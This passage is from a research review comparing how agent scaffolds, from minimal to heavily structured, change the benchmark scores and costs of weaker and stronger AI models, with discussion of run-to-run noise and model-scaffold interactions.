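The number of tools seems to matter less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks, then removed either the file-editing tools or the shell, or went back to a release a year older. In each case, the number of tasks the model passed differed by at most one from its ordinary runs. But a 5-point effect would be only about two of the 45 tasks, so this test could easily have missed an effect as large as Freehand's.

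The instructions in a heavy scaffold make models plan and check more. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code with the lighter scaffold Pi, using the same models, tasks and prompts. In Claude Code, the models' reasoning contained more planning and self-correction, and about half of all tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in Pi. The models took 2 to 7 times as many turns, and each success cost 5 to 30 times as much. Success rates were comparable, so the extra planning and checking added cost without making the models much better or worse at solving the tasks.

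These results explain Freehand's lower cost better than its higher scores. They are good evidence that first-party scaffolds as a whole hold frontier models back on these benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that the planning rules in particular are responsible. Adding a fixed workflow to Freehand's prompt and changing nothing else would test the planning explanation directly. That explanation would be much stronger if the workflow alone lowered frontier models' scores by several points and raised those of lower-tier models.

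### A strong model writes the scaffold for a weaker one

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which a strong model designs a scaffold for a weaker one. They used four sets of questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Many of the questions depend on whether a character noticed a change.

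The strong model, or builder, received the rules of the task, sample code for calling the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It could put anything in the scaffold, including prompts, rules for sorting questions by type, checks on answer format, and ordinary code that answered a question without calling the weaker model. The builder tried each version on the 195 questions, examined the mistakes, and revised the scaffold. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

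Of the 72 runs, 57 produced scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% on its own. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did. GPT-5.4-mini improved by about 20 points even with scaffolds it wrote itself.

The other 15 runs were for Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 76.1% on its own. With the same five builders, Gemini-3.5-flash gained 11.0 points and GPT-5.4-mini gained 26.2. The table gives the average scores for each set of questions, in per cent. The changes come from unrounded scores.

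| Question set | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Change | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | With scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM (what one character saw and believes) | 50 | 89 | +39 | 49 | 92 | +42 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 57 | 73 | +16 | 82 | 77 | −4 |
| MMToM-QA (goals inferred from actions) | 41 | 70 | +28 | 75 | 84 | +9 |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 47 | 71 | +24 | 98 | 96 | −2 |

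Overall, the stronger model gained less than the weaker one, but it gained slightly more on BigToM, where both began near 50%. Nearly all of Gemini-3.5-flash's improvement came from BigToM. Qian and colleagues conclude that the gain depends mostly on headroom, the distance between a model's score and 100%. Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75 across all combinations of builder, model and question set.

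Some of that correlation is arithmetic. If scaffolds took every model to about the same final score, the models that started lowest would gain the most, whatever the reason for their low scores. A human-designed scaffold for theory-of-mind questions came close to doing this, with GPT-5.4-mini reaching 93.9% and Gemini-3.5-flash 94.1%. The five builders' scaffolds also closed a similar share of each model's distance to a perfect score, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini-3.5-flash.

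### Why the gain shrinks and when it turns into a loss

A scaffold corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own, f the share of its wrong answers that the scaffold fixes, and b the share of its right answers that the scaffold breaks. Then

gain = f × (1 − a) − b × a

As a model's starting accuracy (a) rises, it has fewer wrong answers for a scaffold to fix and more right answers for it to break. The eight strongest scaffolds that Qian and colleagues examined, all written for GPT-5.4-mini, fixed an average of 83% of wrong answers (f = 0.83) and broke an average of 7% of right ones (b = 0.07). At those rates, a model that starts at 49% gains 39 points, one that starts at 76% gains 15, and one that starts at 98% loses 5. The gain turns into a loss at about 92%. These calculations use the same f and b for every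 model, so a scaffold can lower scores near the top of the scale even if it constrains strong models no more than weak ones.

This accounts for the small loss on MuMA-ToM, where Gemini-3.5-flash started at 98%, but not for the loss on Hi-ToM, where it started at 82% and still had plenty of mistakes to fix. With those values of f and b, the formula predicts a gain of 9 points on Hi-ToM, but the model lost 4. The scaffolds must have fixed fewer of its mistakes, broken more of its right answers, or both. One likely reason is that their rules for nested beliefs weren't very good. For example, rules that work three times out of four would help a model that gets 57% right by itself and hurt one that gets 82%.

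Gemini-3.5-flash fell below its starting score in 9 of the 20 combinations of question set and builder, at least once with each of the five builders, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. Even Gemini-3.5-flash's best scaffold, which raised its overall score to 93.9%, made 63 right answers wrong while fixing 772 wrong ones. The builders seem to have adjusted somewhat to the stronger model, writing fewer rules for Gemini-3.5-flash and more often letting it answer MuMA-ToM questions by itself, but they still sometimes intervened where it was already doing well.

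Qian and colleagues' results provide little evidence about planning structures, because the tasks were questions to answer, with no long series of actions to plan. The builders' most successful method was to answer questions with code instead of the model, and scaffolds that did this more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 used code for practically every question and scored 87.9%, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to the score attributed to it. Requiring the model to reason step by step made no visible difference. The seven scaffolds with an extra checking pass scored lower than the rest, although that may reflect which builders chose to add one.

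Gemini-3.5-flash is also one of Google's lighter models. It was the stronger of two fairly weak models, so the comparison can't show how the same treatment would affect a frontier model.

### Strong models that gain nothing

In October 2026, Naresh Jain gave two OpenAI models the same programming job ten times each, with and without a scaffold. The scaffold supplied machine-readable specifications and had the agent keep checking its work against them. The job was to build a web service that responds in prescribed ways when other services fail. A separate program then ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents had never seen.

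*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary by an AI agent called Foma, reports that the cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 3 of 10 runs without the scaffold and all 10 with it. GPT-6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, passed all 10 runs either way, but with the scaffold it used about 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost $2.68 per attempt, up from $0.41. Luna with the scaffold cost $0.27 per successful run, making it the cheapest reliable option.

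Luna's rejected runs still passed 94.8% of the functional checks, and its mistakes were in details such as which status code to return when an order timed out. The specifications came with worked examples of exactly these failures. Luna may have needed the scaffold's information more than its checking routine, but Jain tested the two only together.

Sol showed no gain, and it had no room to improve because it already passed every time. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest loss, since ten passes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. All forty runs were of a single job, so the experiment does little more than illustrate the pattern.

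An average effect of zero can also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks, running each model in its maker's scaffold and in deepagents, a scaffold tied to neither company. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

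For Opus 4.8, however, the effect varied with the type of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks that involved changing existing code, and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and says that the finding needs a planned replication. If it holds up, the scaffold affects both kinds of task even though the average shows little difference, so the overall score would mislead an evaluator who cared mainly about one kind.

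Arjmandi's cost estimates suggest that a company's own scaffold isn't always the more expensive choice. Per solved task, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's, though missing usage records make the Anthropic figure very uncertain. Deepagents was neutral between the two companies but wasn't designed to be minimal, so this result doesn't contradict Freehand's. It does show that replacing a company's own scaffold saves money only if the replacement uses less.

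### Comparisons across more models

Two models are too few to establish a trend. Ramp, a financial software company, tested more models on coding tasks, each in its own scaffold and in a generic one with only bash. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) compares the gap between the two results for 13 of these models with their scores on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table lists the three models that lost the most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost the least.

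| Model | Ability index | Own scaffold (% solved) | Bash-only scaffold (% solved) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

More capable models generally lost less when run outside their own scaffold, though the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Ability accounted for about 30% of the variation between models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder, for example, have almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. One obvious possible explanation is that their makers trained them differently.

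Only one of the 13 models, Opus 5.5, did better in the generic scaffold. For the rest, the benefit of their own scaffold shrank without turning negative. This is the milder version of the hypothesis, and it differs from Luo and colleagues' finding that frontier models lose about 5 points in first-party scaffolds. Both results can be right, because Ramp's generic scaffold took away the specialised tools, while Freehand also gave the model control of its memory and time limits. If removing tools barely changes a frontier model's score, the extra points in Freehand may come from that control. The benchmarks and models also differ, so this is only a guess.

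*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for scientific research tasks, supports the other half of the hypothesis, that structure holds back stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code and 64.6% in Hermes Agent, another elaborate scaffold, but did better in a minimal one. As with Freehand, a strong model did worse in its own maker's scaffold. The weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold, so the elaborate ones did not noticeably help it.

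The choice of scaffold mattered more for frontier models here, whereas Starace predicted that it would matter less for them on GAIA. MiniMax-M2.7 may have lacked the knowledge or judgement that the research tasks demanded, which structure would not supply. A scaffold can waste more ability in a strong model, and on hard tasks a good scaffold may also bring out more.

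## Evidence that stronger models can gain the most

On the research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher*, Claude Opus 4.7 did best in a minimal scaffold. Starace found nearly the opposite with the same model on GAIA. A scaffold that made Opus plan and then check its work raised its score on the harder questions by 28 points. This was the largest gain of any model in the study, contrary to the pre-registered prediction.

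### Five models and three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace compared three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from weakest to strongest) with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 139 questions came from two of GAIA's difficulty levels, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. An agent has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps to answer them. A program marks its short final answer.

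Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds: ReAct, planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater. That makes 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error.

The main measure was the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, declining as Starace predicted. On the harder questions, it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. A statistical test on all the runs confirmed that the scaffolds affected some models more than others (p < 0.0001), but the pattern did not match the prediction.

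A gap doesn't show whether structure helped or hurt, so the next table gives each model's score in ReAct, the lightest of the three scaffolds, and the change in points when the model was run in one of the others. The table leaves out 314 runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Level 1, ReAct (%) | Level 1, planner-actor-rater | Level 1, planner-then-executor | Level 2, ReAct (%) | Level 2, planner-actor-rater | Level 2, planner-then-executor |
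|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | +2.4 | −22.5 | 31.4 | +19.3 | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | +12.9 | +13.4 | 52.3 | +22.1 | +18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | −2.4 | +0.6 | 55.8 | +27.9 | +26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | +4.4 | +5.7 | 69.4 | +5.8 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | +3.1 | +3.8 | 76.4 | +1.6 | +5.8 |

Haiku's large gap on the easier questions comes almost entirely from a loss, so the drop in the gaps from 25 to 3 as the models get stronger is not evidence that structure helps weak models more. Of the three models, only Sonnet, the middle one in strength, clearly gained on those questions.

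The scaffolds' effect depended more consistently on question difficulty than on model strength. In nine of the ten comparisons in the table, the structured scaffold did better relative to ReAct on the harder questions than on the easier ones. The exception is GPT-5.5 with planner-actor-rater, where neither change is distinguishable from chance.

Starace offers two explanations for the size of Opus's gain, and both could be true. A poor scaffold may waste more ability in a strong model when the task is hard. The strong models may also have had no room to improve on the easier questions, where no combination of model and scaffold scored above 85%.

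Whether stronger models gain the most also depends on how strength is measured. Opus is the most capable of the three Claude models, but in ReAct it answered only 55.8% of the harder questions, about 20 points below GPT-5.5. With each model's better structured scaffold, the gains mostly shrink as the ReAct score rises: from the lowest score to the highest, they are 22 points for Sonnet, 28 for Opus, 17 for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus may have gained so much because ReAct suited it unusually badly.

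### Planning without tools halved the weakest model's score

With the planner-then-executor scaffold, Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions if failed runs count as wrong, compared with 45.9% with ReAct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that structure compensates for the limitations of weak models. Haiku was also the only model that planner-then-executor clearly hurt at either level.

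With the same tools in planner-actor-rater, Haiku scored 25 points higher on the easier questions and 26 points higher on the harder ones. In both scaffolds, a planner that can't use tools writes the first plan, but only planner-actor-rater lets the planner see what the actor has tried and revise the plan. A weak model that plans badly probably needs the chance to replan more than a strong one does. The small Qwen model in Thangarajah and colleagues' study gained from its own plans, but its planner had explored the code before writing them.

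The executor also starts with a fresh prompt, and Starace told the planner to restate the required answer format so that the executor wouldn't miss it. If Haiku's plans left out details of the question or the format, the executor could have done sensible work and still submitted a wrong answer. Starace did not test this, so it is only a guess.

Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, the scaffold that hurt Haiku. On the harder questions, it scored 86.0% with that scaffold, the highest score of any combination, and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. Gemini with planner-then-executor was also the cheapest combination in the study, at $0.23 per correct answer on the harder questions and $0.14 on the easier ones. So structured scaffolds don't always cost more, although they did in most of the coding studies.

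Starace had expected planner-then-executor to do especially well on questions that came with documents to read, since planning the order of steps in advance seems to help with those. The data did not support this. But only 16 questions had such documents. Haiku failed most of them, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly in ReAct, so the test had little chance of showing a benefit for those three models.

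### Different tools and failed runs

The scaffolds in this study also differed in their tools, which weakens the study's most striking result. The ReAct agent came ready-made from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and had a web browser. The other two scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search service where one was available. Switching from a browser to Anthropic's search service might have raised a Claude model's score considerably, even without any instruction to plan.

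The search tool could also explain why planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength. But each family had its own search service, so the study can't separate how a family responds to structure from the quality of its search.

Only the comparison between planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor keeps the tools the same. Haiku's two scores differed by 25 points on the easier questions and 26 on the harder ones, while Sonnet's and Opus's never differed by more than 4 points, which could be due to chance. So Haiku, the weakest Claude model, was by far the most sensitive to the choice between these scaffolds at both difficulty levels, as Starace originally predicted. But this comparison doesn't measure how much either scaffold helps compared with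 a lighter one, and Opus's 28 points came from a comparison of that kind.

The failed runs are another problem. During the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its published software could not read. The error affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. Counting these runs as wrong changes the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus to 23, 7 and 13 points on the easier questions and 20, 10 and 14 on the harder ones. Sonnet is then the least sensitive of the three at both difficulty levels, and the steady decline on the easier questions disappears.

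Excluding the failed runs is fairer than counting them all as wrong, but it may overstate how well the structured scaffolds perform. The fault tended to occur after Inspect had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, so the failed runs were probably longer than average and may have involved harder questions. Opus's true gap on the harder questions is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points, and even 14 points is a large effect for a frontier model.

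Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although the registered plan had called for it to be on. A model that plans privately before acting has less need of a scaffold that prompts it to plan, so the benefits might be smaller in ordinary use. The answers to these questions are also public, and models may have memorised some, which would raise scores in every scaffold and narrow the gaps.

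### Fewer tool calls and more recoveries

Agents in the structured scaffolds did less work and were more likely to recover from a mistake. The table gives averages over the five models on the harder questions. The recovery rate is the share of runs with at least one failed tool call that still ended in the right answer.

| Scaffold | Tool calls per run | Time per run (seconds) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
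| ReAct | 22.0 | 151 | 38% |
| Planner-actor-rater | 8.8 | 115 | 57% |
| Planner-then-executor | 6.4 | 93 | 51% |

Agents in the structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often partly because they answered more questions correctly overall. But errors also seem to have reduced accuracy less in those scaffolds. In ReAct, runs with a failed call were about 19 points less accurate than the average run, compared with about 9 points in planner-actor-rater and 12 in planner-then-executor.

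Starace suggests that a rater can notice an error and send the work back, and that a written plan may remain usable after one step fails. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Both would help account for the larger benefits on the harder questions, since errors were rarer on the easier ones, where no tool call failed in four of the 15 combinations.

The number of tool calls is less informative. A browser usually needs a separate call for each page or click, while a single search can return several results, so ReAct's 22 calls may be due more to its browser than to how it plans.

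### Ten models in a minimal and a full scaffold

With only three Claude models, it is hard to see where a trend begins or ends. Hu and colleagues, who studied individual scaffold parts, also compared five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranked by an independent index of coding ability. They ran each model in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a commercial-style scaffold with many more tools and components.

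The first benchmark was SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified but also tests agents on fixing real software issues. On a random sample of 300 tasks, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points for Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The hypothesis predicts this decline, but even the strongest model still did better with OpenCode.

Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode helped those in the middle much more than the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, or the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. R1 hardly improved, and V4-Pro solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in the minimal scaffold. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which a model needs some ability before it can use a complex scaffold, and a strong enough model no longer needs one.

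DeepSeek-V4-Pro still failed about two thirds of the tasks, so a lack of room to improve can't explain why OpenCode helped it so little. Older results from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard also suggest that having less room to improve doesn't fully explain a stronger model's smaller gain. The OpenHands scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Between the two models, the share of tasks that mini-SWE-agent left unsolved fell by about a quarter, but the gain from OpenHands fell by 60%.

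The run records suggest how models used the extra components. In OpenCode, every Qwen model took between 36 and 38 steps per task, but the average number of tool calls rose from 40 for the weakest model to 72 for the strongest, so the stronger models did more in each step. DeepSeek-R1 took only 9 steps in OpenCode, half as many as in the minimal scaffold, so it barely used what OpenCode offered. It may have been struggling with the format of its tool calls, as it did in Liu and colleagues' study. If so, a different format might help it more than a different plan.

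These samples are small for the differences involved. On 300 tasks, six points is 18 tasks and 2.67 points is 8. If the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, chance alone would typically shift each difference by about 8 tasks, so a decline from 18 to 8 is no larger than chance would be expected to produce. However, the gap narrowed gradually over five Qwen models and declined similarly on the leaderboard, which makes a real trend more likely than this calculation suggests.

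### The same models on longer, more open tasks

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding tasks from their component study, and on GitTaskBench, where the agent must work out how to use an existing code project to do a real job. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did consistently better with OpenCode, and it did not help the weaker models more than the stronger ones.

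On GitTaskBench, the weakest models to benefit were Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 is mid-range in its family, so a model doesn't always need to be close to the frontier to benefit.

The exact turning points are unreliable because the comparisons used only 70 ProgramBench tasks and 54 GitTaskBench tasks, and a single GitTaskBench task is worth almost 2 points. Hu and colleagues later ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, which gives more reliable numbers.

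| Model | OpenCode's advantage on SWE-bench Pro (300 tasks) | OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench (200 tasks) | Claude Code's advantage on ProgramBench (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +2.67 | +8.80 | +9.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.6 | +7.34 | +7.62 |

The same models gained little from OpenCode when repairing issues (SWE-bench Pro) but a good deal when rebuilding programs (ProgramBench). Scoring may explain some of the difference. SWE-bench Pro scores each repair as pass or fail, so it would miss the partial improvements that ProgramBench captures when a rebuilt program passes more of its tests but not all.

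Hu and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain most of the difference. Repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions in a few files. Developers have also trained models heavily on this kind of work, so a strong model may already follow the routine that a scaffold would impose. Rebuilding a program, by contrast, has no standard routine and can require tens of thousands of lines of code.

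Planning may have contributed little to these gains, since a to-do list barely helped either model in the component study. The comparison of ten models is therefore only weak evidence about planning structures, though it is good evidence about full scaffolds.

### Large gains at the frontier on ARC-AGI-3

A very strong model can still depend heavily on its scaffold. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. The model reached that score in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, with the company's own memory features, but scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement of the 100% score.

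GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, gained almost 30 points. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gained about 36 points at the highest reasoning effort, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had gained 25. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have gained more because it reached the maximum score of 100%.

Stronger models appear to gain more in these figures, but other results on the same benchmark show the opposite. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra gained about 80 points at low reasoning effort, more than twice its gain at the highest effort.

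Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even higher final score for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on ARC Prize's list. The gain of 70 points is only a rough figure, because Strands makes the scaffold it tested and may not have used the same games as ARC Prize. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, also describes a lighter model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, that scored 96.42 after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. The manuals covered the games in the test, so Gemini was no longer facing unfamiliar puzzles.

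ARC-AGI-3 shows that frontier models can gain a lot from a better scaffold, but it doesn't show that they gain more than weaker models do. The gains come from memory rather than planning.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Nobody told Astra what to build. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the game. A weaker model with the same access to code might have done much less with it. This is the clearest example of how a scaffold could add more to a strong model than to a weak one.

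### An account by task difficulty

One explanation fits most of the evidence on both sides. On routine tasks, a scaffold gives weak models a way of working that strong models already have. On long, open tasks, even strong models misdirect their effort, so a scaffold can help them too, and they are better able to use its tools, helpers and checks than weaker models, which can't use them at all below some level of ability.

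A rough formula shows how these effects combine:

benefit = (share of tasks where structure could prevent a failure) × (share of those failures the model manages to prevent with it) − (cost of the structure)

Stronger models have fewer failures for the structure to prevent, but they are better at using it. The benefit is therefore largest for models of intermediate strength, and on harder tasks it peaks at stronger models. This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the structure itself always lowers the score by 3 points.

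| Task and model | Preventable failures (% of tasks) | Share prevented | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, weak | 40 | 10% | +1 |
| Routine, middling | 25 | 40% | +7 |
| Routine, strong | 5 | 80% | +1 |
| Open, weak | 50 | 2% | −2 |
| Open, middling | 50 | 12% | +3 |
| Open, strong | 40 | 40% | +13 |

The routine rows resemble the DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro, where the models in the middle gained most. If all five Qwen models were already past that peak, the benefit would only decline as the models got stronger, as it did. The open rows resemble the results on ProgramBench. The toy model of task length produced a similar reversal, but there the cause was errors building up over many steps.

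On this account, studies can reach opposite conclusions because they cover different parts of the same curve. Comparing a weak model with a middling one would show that structure helps the stronger model more, while comparing a middling model with a strong one on the same tasks would show that it helps the weaker model more. A model's strength also depends on the task. GPT-6 Sol had nothing to gain from Jain's scaffold because it already passed every run, but it might well benefit from the same scaffold on a much harder task.

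### Results that do not fit

Haiku's result in planner-then-executor is the hardest to reconcile with this account. GAIA's easier questions are about the closest the benchmark has to routine tasks, and Haiku is a weak model that still answered nearly half of them in ReAct. Structure should have helped it, or at worst made no difference, but its score halved. The account can explain this only if the harm from structure also varies with the model, so that a rigid plan lowers a poor planner's score by far more than 3 points.

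Haiku also gained more from planner-actor-rater on the harder questions (19 points) than on the easier ones (2 points), although a weak model's benefit should shrink as tasks get harder. Perhaps the harder questions were still within its reach, and on the easier ones it made few errors that a rater could catch, even though it failed more than half of those questions.

Frontier models did worse in their makers' full scaffolds than in Freehand, and Opus 4.7 did best in a minimal scaffold on scientific research tasks, which are surely among the more open ones. These results count against the idea that full scaffolds multiply a strong model's ability on open tasks. However, Freehand may give a strong model just as much to work with, including control over its own memory, and leave out only the rules. In that case, the gains on ProgramBench would come from added tools and information, and a fixed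 workflow would still lower a strong model's performance.

The ARC-AGI-3 results do not fit this pattern well either, since GPT-6 Astra gained most at low effort. The adapted scaffold restored information that the standard one had discarded, and a model needs little skill to benefit from that.

The account can be adjusted in so many ways that it risks fitting any result. A weak model's failure to gain can be explained by saying it is below the floor, and a strong model's by saying the task was routine for it. Hu and colleagues chose their benchmarks in advance but explained the difference between them after seeing the scores. A fair test would have to rank the tasks beforehand, for instance by how long they take a skilled person, and run at least four or five models on all of them in two scaffolds with the same tools and memory. The account predicts that the strongest model's benefit would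 grow with task length over most of the range, while the weakest model's would fall towards zero or below.

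## Separating a scaffold's effect from chance and from changes to the test

Many of the gains and losses described so far are between 2 and 10 points, and many come from a single run of each model in each scaffold. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold can move a score by that much. A scaffold can also change the task or how the marking program reads the answer, which can change the score even if the model works no better or worse.

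### The parts of a score

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split an agent's average score on a set of medical tasks into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and chance. For a result on a single task, the formula also needs a part for the task's difficulty:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + task effect + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average across all the scaffolds is above or below the overall average. The scaffold effect is how far a scaffold's average across all the models is above or below that same overall average. The interaction is the part of a particular model and scaffold pair's average that those two effects don't explain, so it is positive when a model does unusually well in a particular scaffold. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than the average one, and noise is the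 variation between reruns. Tasks can also interact with scaffolds, as they may have in Arjmandi's study, but the formula omits this for simplicity.

Suppose two models get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Structured scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 40% |
| Strong | 70% | 60% |

The overall average is 50%, and the model effects are −15 points for the weak model and +15 for the strong one. Both scaffolds average 50%, so the scaffold effect is zero. In the structured scaffold, the interaction is +5 points for the weak model and −5 for the strong one. A study that reported only the average effect of structure would miss that it raises the weak model's score by 10 points and lowers the strong model's by the same amount.

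The hypothesis that structure helps weak models more than strong ones is a claim about the interaction between model and scaffold. If the strong model scored 70% in both scaffolds, and so lost nothing, the interaction would still exist at half the size. A significant interaction test also doesn't show which model benefits more from structure, as Starace's GAIA results illustrate.

Interactions are also harder to measure than scaffold effects, because the weak model's gain minus the strong model's gain contains the noise of four scores instead of two. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about twice as many runs of each model-scaffold combination as detecting an equally large difference between two scaffolds with one model.

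### How much scores move when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and that the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the least random setting.

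If σ is the standard deviation between reruns and δ is the true difference between two scaffolds, a common approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

runs needed in each scaffold ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between scaffolds takes 9 runs with each scaffold, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers match Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis. Detecting a 2-point interaction between two models and two scaffolds would take about 18 runs of each of the four combinations. Most of the studies above made between one and three runs.

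Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of model and scaffold 52 times each on a single task, in which agents improved a program that predicts late flights. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best and worst pairings' average scores were only 0.0095 apart. A comparison based on three runs per pairing would have put the weaker pairing first between 28% and 44% of the time.

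Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then moved to a larger model, which gained more than twice as much in one scaffold, pi, as in the other two, an apparent interaction between model and scaffold. When they scored the same programs on flights from a later year, however, the gain in pi was no longer distinguishable from the gains in the other two. Reruns reduce chance variation on the tasks tested, but they can't show that a result holds on other tasks or data.

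Small samples can also make model rankings appear to depend on the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet in another, and came last in a third. The noise in a single trial was about as large as the spread between scaffolds, so a rerun might have produced a different order.

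### Scaffold swaps compared with reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* compares scaffold effects with the differences between identical reruns. It ran seven models in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and in two fuller scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode. It then reran every model with nothing changed, five of them in all three scaffolds. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and were divided into the 45 hardest, each estimated to take at least an hour, and 447 others, of which 445 could produce a usable score.

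The main measure was the share of tasks that an agent passed in one run and failed in another. The table gives the median for the 45 hardest tasks and how similar the sets of edited files were, where 1 means identical.

| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

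Switching scaffolds changed no more task outcomes than rerunning the same scaffold. Some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, so pass rates moved by less than 13 points.

Equal shares don't prove that the scaffolds were equally good, since a better scaffold could change the same number of outcomes, mostly in its favour. But if a scaffold had its own strengths, the tasks that only it passed in one run should tend to be the ones that only it passed in the next. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds passed a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold passed both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, about what chance would produce. In the same comparison between the two models, the same model passed both times in 10 of 15 cases.

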